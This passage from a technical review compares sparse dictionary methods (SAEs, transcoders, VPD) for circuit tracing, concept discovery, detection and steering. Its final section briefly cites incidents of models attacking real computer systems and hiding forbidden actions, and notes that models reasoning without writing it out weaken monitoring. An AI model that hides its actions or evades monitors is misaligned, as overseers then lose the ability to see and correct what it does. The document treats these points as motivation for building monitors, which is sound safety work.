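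VPD gets mixed results on its own test of faithfulness. In principle, removing any combination of the pieces that VPD marks as unneeded should leave the output unchanged. When an algorithm took 20 steps to search for the most harmful combination, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 nats. After 160 steps it was 25.3 nats, so some of these pieces clearly matter in combination. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think VPD needs to be completely robust, since a search can exploit tiny effects that never matter in practice, but they would like it to be more robust than this.

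VPD held up better than transcoders trained on the model's output when the inputs changed. It raised the model's loss by 0.32 to 0.42 nats whether each layer received the original activations or ones containing earlier errors, whereas switching between the two made those transcoders fail. On the inputs they had been trained on, the best of those transcoders raised the loss less than VPD did. The evidence for VPD on language models comes from this model and an even smaller one. The two approaches can also be combined. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) reports that a transcoder-based method for splitting weights scored higher than several VPD variants on three larger models.

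### Checking a mechanism

The most direct check is to intervene on the original model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a circuit graph is only a hypothesis about the original model until someone tests it there. In one well-known test, researchers replaced the Texas latents with California ones while the model was working out the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the original model answered "Sacramento".

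An intervention can distinguish competing accounts only if they predict different results. Changing $a$ in the Boolean network changes the answer under both the true circuit and the lookup table. Erasing $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ before the second layer distinguishes them, because the real network then always outputs 0, while the lookup table still gives the right answer. For language models, Lange and colleagues likewise recommend blocking what one layer passes to the next instead of removing a single neuron.

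Unusual inputs can also reveal a wrong mechanism, but less reliably. A reader suggested testing the Boolean CLT on values other than 1 and −1. Lange agreed that a faithful replacement should behave like the original on new data, and thought this might be related to an unexplained finding that CLTs do badly on memorized text. But Lange considers faithfulness a stronger requirement than matching behavior, because two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly while one uses repeated addition and the other uses the method taught in school. The reader replied that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about unusual inputs.

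The lookup table shows how easily such a test can miss the problem. Its final output equals the real network's for every input with values between −1 and 1, including fractions. But the intermediate values differ when $a = 1$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 0$, where $e$ is 1 in the network and 0 in the table. The final outputs differ only outside the range, for example when $a = 1.5$, $b = -1.5$ and $c = d = 0$, where the network outputs 1 and the table outputs 0. A better test would compare the model's internal activations, as well as its predictions, on unusual inputs.

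He and colleagues built two noisy networks that have different internal connections but, at a fixed delay, the same output probabilities for every input. No number of input-output trials can distinguish them, but recording one internal unit does so with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

Comparing dictionaries is the easiest check, and it is most useful when the dictionaries disagree. If a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders imply different circuits, as they did for the MIT licence, at least one graph is incomplete or wrong, and the difference suggests which step to intervene on. Agreement is weaker evidence because dictionaries can share a bias. For example, the training objective would favor memorizing Olah's repeated input in every transcoder trained on it, whatever the random seed.

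A better comparison would be with a second transcoder, trained on the same data without the repeated input. If the second transcoder accurately reconstructs the network's output on that input without a latent dedicated to it, the memorization probably comes from the first transcoder's training, not the network. If it is inaccurate on that input but accurate on similar ones, the network itself may have memorized the input.

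## Which scores matter for discovering features, detecting known concepts and steering?

Circuit tracing requires a dictionary that follows the network's own steps, but other uses don't. A researcher auditing a model for unexpected concepts needs latents that reveal them, even if the latents' connections are wrong. Detecting a known concept requires classifying new text correctly, and steering requires changing the model's output as intended. Reconstruction error doesn't directly measure any of these, and an explanation score measures only part of what the auditor needs.

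### Discovering concepts nobody listed in advance

Discovery means finding concepts in a model or dataset that nobody thought to look for. *Position* (2025) recommends SAEs for this purpose. It distinguishes tasks where a concept is the input, such as detecting French text, from tasks where a concept is the output, such as searching for hidden biases. On this view, the poor results of SAEs come from tasks with known concepts, so they aren't a reason to avoid using SAEs for discovery.

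The most direct score for discovery would be the number of new and correct findings a person makes in a fixed amount of reading, compared with the number they make using a simpler method. This score depends on how readable the descriptions are and how many concepts have a latent (the dictionary's coverage).

Loss increase is a poor guide here because the dictionary doesn't have to replace any part of the model. It is also barely affected by errors on rare concepts. If a dictionary misses a concept that occurs on one token in 100,000, and the error adds 1 nat to the loss on that token, the average loss rises by only 0.00001 nats, which is negligible next to a typical total increase of about 0.1 nats.

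### What an average explanation score leaves out

Descriptions matter more, but their average score leaves out any concept for which a dictionary has no latent. Suppose a model uses 100 concepts. Dictionary A has latents for 60 of them, and their descriptions each score 0.90. Dictionary B has the same 60 latents and 30 more for harder concepts, whose descriptions each score 0.75. B's average is 0.85, so A looks better even though it misses 30 concepts that B reveals.

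Some descriptions are also wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found a latent that identified Italian items with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so anyone searching the descriptions for Italy would have missed it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) notes that the automatic descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing dictionaries, often focus on single tokens and miss abstract concepts.

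Gaps in a latent's activity are harder to spot. When Karvonen and colleagues increased the size of SAEs from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, explanation scores generally rose for every architecture, but absorption also got worse. It worsened only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. Latents in the larger SAEs were easier to describe on average, but more of the general ones were inactive where their descriptions implied they should be active.

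### Better concepts with middling reconstruction

Matryoshka SAEs are the clearest case of a dictionary that does better on concepts than on reconstruction. As *SynthSAEBench* (2026) explains, their loss adds up the errors of several reconstructions, each using only the first $m$ latents:

$$\mathcal L = \sum_{m\in\mathcal M}\lVert a-\hat a_m\rVert^2.$$

Suppose "mammal" is among the first 1,000 latents and "pig" comes later. The reconstruction from the first 1,000 has to represent pigs without the "pig" latent, so a "mammal" latent that ignored pigs would increase the error. This discourages absorption. But the early latents have to work for several reconstructions, which probably makes the full reconstruction a little worse.

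On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs led on five of SAEBench's eight measures, mostly at an L0 between 40 and 200. The five were absorption, causal editing, sparse probing, spurious correlation removal and a test of whether switching off the latents for one class harms only that class's classifier. At an L0 below 100, however, they ranked fifth of seven architectures for loss recovered, behind BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU and Gated SAEs. Someone choosing by the sparsity and reconstruction frontier alone would have rejected the architecture that was best at separating concepts.

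The result may not hold for every model. The advantage in spurious correlation removal disappeared on the much smaller Pythia-160M, perhaps because that model represents the tested concepts less well. All the SAEs read the residual stream, so the ranking doesn't cover transcoders. Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining the eight measures into one score, since the weights would be arbitrary.

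### Mislabelled sentences and stray full stops

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAEs could reveal problems in datasets, including CoLA, a standard collection of English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. In an SAE with about 1 million latents, one latent was active on ungrammatical text and predicted the labels with an AUC of 0.76. It was also active on some sentences labelled grammatical, and many of these looked ungrammatical.

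To check, the team had three language models judge 1,000 random sentences. The models' majority verdict differed from CoLA's label on 25% of them. Native speakers had disagreed with 13% of the labels in the dataset's original validation, so the language models may have been too strict, but both checks found a substantial number of doubtful labels.

On the sentences where the majority rejected the label, the latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression, an ordinary classifier trained directly on the activations. Measured against the majority's judgement, the two were about equally accurate over all sentences, so the latent must have done worse than logistic regression on the rest. The team later found that logistic regression could also pick out the mislabelled sentences.

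The second problem was in a dataset for distinguishing ChatGPT's writing from human writing. One latent separated the two with an AUC of 0.82 but responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space, so a classifier could do well without learning about style. Applying logistic regression to 2.8 million tokens of other text led to the same conclusion.

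Whether these cases favour SAEs depends on how novelty is judged. The researchers found both problems through the latents, which is what an auditor wants from a discovery tool. But finding them didn't require an SAE, and the team had started with a labelled dataset each time. Kantamneni and colleagues see a practical advantage in having ready-made descriptions of the latents. They also see a theoretical advantage, because a dictionary can reveal several independent properties while a classifier gives only one direction. The latent for copyright refusals in GPT-OSS-20B was less expected, although it came from a crosscoder comparing two models.

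The evidence on how well transcoders discover features is indirect. Their latents are easier to describe than those of SAEs, and in *Sparse Transformer* they matched the model's known units more closely. Neither result shows how many unknown concepts a researcher would find with transcoders in an ordinary model.

### Detecting a concept that already has a name

For detecting a known concept with labelled examples, the most direct score is accuracy on new text, including text unlike the examples. The baseline should be an ordinary supervised probe trained on the same activations, since it can use any direction in them. A classifier built on latents has only the information that the dictionary's encoder keeps, so to match the probe, the latents must make the concept easier to learn from the examples.

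Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with baselines on 113 datasets, each built around a yes-or-no question such as whether a headline was on the front page. They used the activation at each text's last token in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. The SAE probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes. The baselines were logistic regression on the activation itself and four other standard methods.

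For each dataset, the team picked the method with the best AUC on validation data and measured its AUC on test data, first without SAE probes among the candidates and then with them. With up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe had the best validation AUC on 14 of the 113 datasets, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC. This can happen because a method can look best on validation data by luck. SAE probes also gave no meaningful average improvement when examples were scarce or the classes were unbalanced, and they did no better than logistic regression when some labels were wrong.

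They often did worse than logistic regression when the text changed. A latent described as "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after translation into French. It wasn't active on the French phrase at all. The description was accurate for the English text, so an explanation score based on English text wouldn't have revealed the problem.

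A weak baseline can make SAEs look much better. On a random subset of the datasets, SAE probes that used each latent's maximum activation over the whole text beat last-token baselines 19.6% of the time. Adding a baseline that could also use the whole text cut this to 8.7%, which is at most five wins because the subset had no more than 60 datasets. Newer SAE architectures did slightly better than older ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

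The best L0 can also depend on whether the goal is detection or readability, since SAEs with a higher L0 made better probes in these tests but sparser SAEs are often easier to interpret. The closest evidence for transcoders comes from sparse probing of skip transcoders, where results were mixed and showed no clear advantage over SAEs.

### Good detectors can be poor steering directions

*AxBench* tests detection and steering on the same concepts. Wu and colleagues took 500 descriptions of SAE latents for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, using the chat versions of both models. For each concept, a language model then wrote texts that contain it and difficult texts that don't.

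For steering, a language model rated the output from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read as fluent text. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while a single 0 makes the overall score 0. These are the averages over the four layers:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
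| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between class averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The SAEs did badly even though the concepts came from descriptions of their own latents. For detection, much of the problem was the choice of latent. Picking the latent with 144 labelled examples raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917, but a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

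Choosing latents with labelled examples didn't improve steering, and the linear probe was among the best detectors but one of the worst for steering. A simple example shows how a direction can detect a concept well but steer poorly. Suppose an activation has two entries, $a_1 = c + n$ and $a_2 = n$, where $c$ is the strength of the concept and $n$ is something unrelated. The direction $(1, -1)$ detects the concept perfectly because $a_1 - a_2 = c$. But the concept changes only the first entry, while steering along $(1, -1)$ also changes the second, which may affect later layers in the same way as a change in $n$.

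An SAE detects features with its encoder and writes them with its decoder. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) therefore treats the decoder directions as the learned features. A score that depends only on when a latent is active, like an explanation score or a detection AUC, doesn't test the direction used for steering.

### A better result for SAEs

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that *AxBench* underestimated SAEs because it used poorly labeled latents. They matched latents in Gemma-2-9B's SAEs to the tags that users gave posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. A latent matched a tag such as "baseball" if it was active on a large enough share of the tokens in posts with that tag but not in other posts. They dropped rare tags and latents with little estimated effect on the output, then kept the 50 best matches for each site.

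With these labels, steering came close to LoRA, a common finetuning method, and at several sites did about as well. In *AxBench*, LoRA had scored about 0.6 on this model and the SAEs 0.14 to 0.19. Prompting was still better.

This shows that some SAE latents steer well, but it doesn't show that a typical one does. Keeping only the best matches removes concepts that have no good SAE latent, and the LoRA reference came from a different set of concepts. The tags may also be easier targets than the original descriptions, since prompting scored higher with them too. But easier concepts don't fully explain the result, because the gap between SAEs and prompting in the concept rating mostly closed.

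Removing the filter for estimated effects on the output made only a modest difference, so latents that reliably detected a tag usually also steered towards it. This result is more favourable to detection scores than the one in *AxBench*. Sparsity also mattered little, although earlier research had found that interpretability and steering were most strongly linked in very sparse SAEs.

In a preliminary report in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner find that features' downstream connections predict which ones will steer behaviour. These connections are more relevant to steering than a score based on the passages that activate a feature, because they reflect how the feature affects the rest of the model.

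Jørgensen and Hansen consider steering a form of "controlled damage", which makes it less useful in products than in research. Researchers can use it to test a latent's description. If steering with a latent described as "baseball" makes the model write about baseball, the description applies to the latent's effect as well as to the text that activates it.

### Steering with transcoder latents

In circuit studies, researchers have steered models with transcoder latents to test explanations of particular predictions. Lange and colleagues, for example, changed a prediction from "sell" to "selling". These studies didn't compare transcoders with prompting or finetuning.

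Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, designed a broader test. They propose a dictionary whose latents at one layer learn to predict the latents at the next. Their baselines include SAEs, transcoders, cross-layer transcoders, crosscoders and end-to-end dictionaries, all retrained in the same codebase for eight models with up to about 2 billion parameters. The targets are positive sentiment and truthful answers. For each latent $i$, they calculate the difference between its average activation on outputs with and without the desired property, $v_i$, and steer with

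$$z' = z + \alpha v.$$

The same strength $\alpha$ can change one dictionary's output much more than another's, so methods are compared at the same KL divergence from the original output. Suppose one method makes 20% more outputs positive with a divergence of 0.5, and another makes 8% more positive with a divergence of 0.1. The first has the larger effect, but the second might do better if its strength were increased until the divergences matched. Matching them matters because in *AxBench*, stronger steering always made models follow instructions less well.

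In this design, the dictionaries' reconstructions also replace the activations at every layer, so their errors build up. Kaneko and colleagues separate the effect of steering from that of these errors. *AxBench* avoids most of the problem by adding a direction to the original activation, and Jørgensen and Hansen add the SAE's reconstruction error back after changing a latent. Reconstruction therefore matters for steering mainly when the reconstruction stays in the model, and a dictionary that reconstructs poorly could do well in the last two tests but badly in one that replaces every layer.

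### Residual stream or MLP?

Where a dictionary reads and writes can matter as much as its type. An SAE on the residual stream receives everything that earlier layers have added and later layers can still use. A transcoder also reads the residual stream, but it only has to keep what helps predict one MLP's output. If an early layer has encoded that a text is French and a later MLP doesn't use that information, training doesn't reward a transcoder for that MLP for learning a latent for French.

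Residual-stream SAEs are a natural choice for detecting and removing concepts, because a transcoder's latents represent only what the MLP adds to the residual stream. Suppose the residual stream contains 5 units along the "French" direction before an MLP, and the MLP adds 1. Switching off the transcoder's French latent removes at most that 1 unit and leaves the other 5. SAEBench's tests of unlearning and concept erasure need latents that contain all the information at a position in the residual stream, so Paulo and colleagues couldn't apply them to transcoders.

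Adding the identity matrix to the skip connection, as they propose, gives a skip transcoder the same target as a residual-stream SAE, $x + y$, but adds no latents. The matrix copies $x$, including the 5 units of French, so switching off latents still can't remove those units. The change also doesn't help someone looking for a latent that represents French.

It can also make reconstruction look much better without improving the dictionary. The error is unchanged, because

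$$(x+y)-(x+\hat y)=y-\hat y.$$

If a transcoder's squared error is 1, its fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 25% when measured against an MLP output with variance 4, but only 1% when measured against a residual stream with variance 100. Using the 1% figure to compare the transcoder with a residual-stream SAE would mostly reward the transcoder for copying its input.

Paulo and colleagues have a better argument for transcoders when someone needs dictionaries at many layers. SAEs on neighbouring layers of the residual stream learn very similar latents, while SAEs on neighbouring MLPs learn different ones. Training a transcoder for each MLP therefore wastes less compute on relearning the same latents. For its Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, Google DeepMind similarly recommends residual-stream SAEs from a few layers for steering and for finding latents connected to behaviour, and transcoders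 from every layer for studying circuits.

### What laboratories now want from these tools

Two leading laboratories have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it considers directly important for making advanced AI safe. The team had already given basic research on SAEs a lower priority, but it still released Gemma Scope 2 for others to use in the same month the paper appeared.

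Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. The team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on basic research into how models think and generalise (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

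One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another reason is the need to investigate incidents, such as models attacking real computer systems or trying to hide actions they weren't allowed to take.

Monitoring and investigation need different scores. Monitoring is a detection problem, so a monitor should have to beat a supervised probe on unfamiliar text. Investigation is closer to discovery, because nobody knows in advance which thought or detail of the context led to the behaviour. A readable description of a feature can suggest a cause, and an intervention can then test it.

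Lindsey argues that less reliable written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activations. Sparse dictionaries are one way to build such monitors, and supervised probes are another. Work on SAEs continues. In the June 2026 edition of *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson describe SAEs that use averages over a whole conversation turn.
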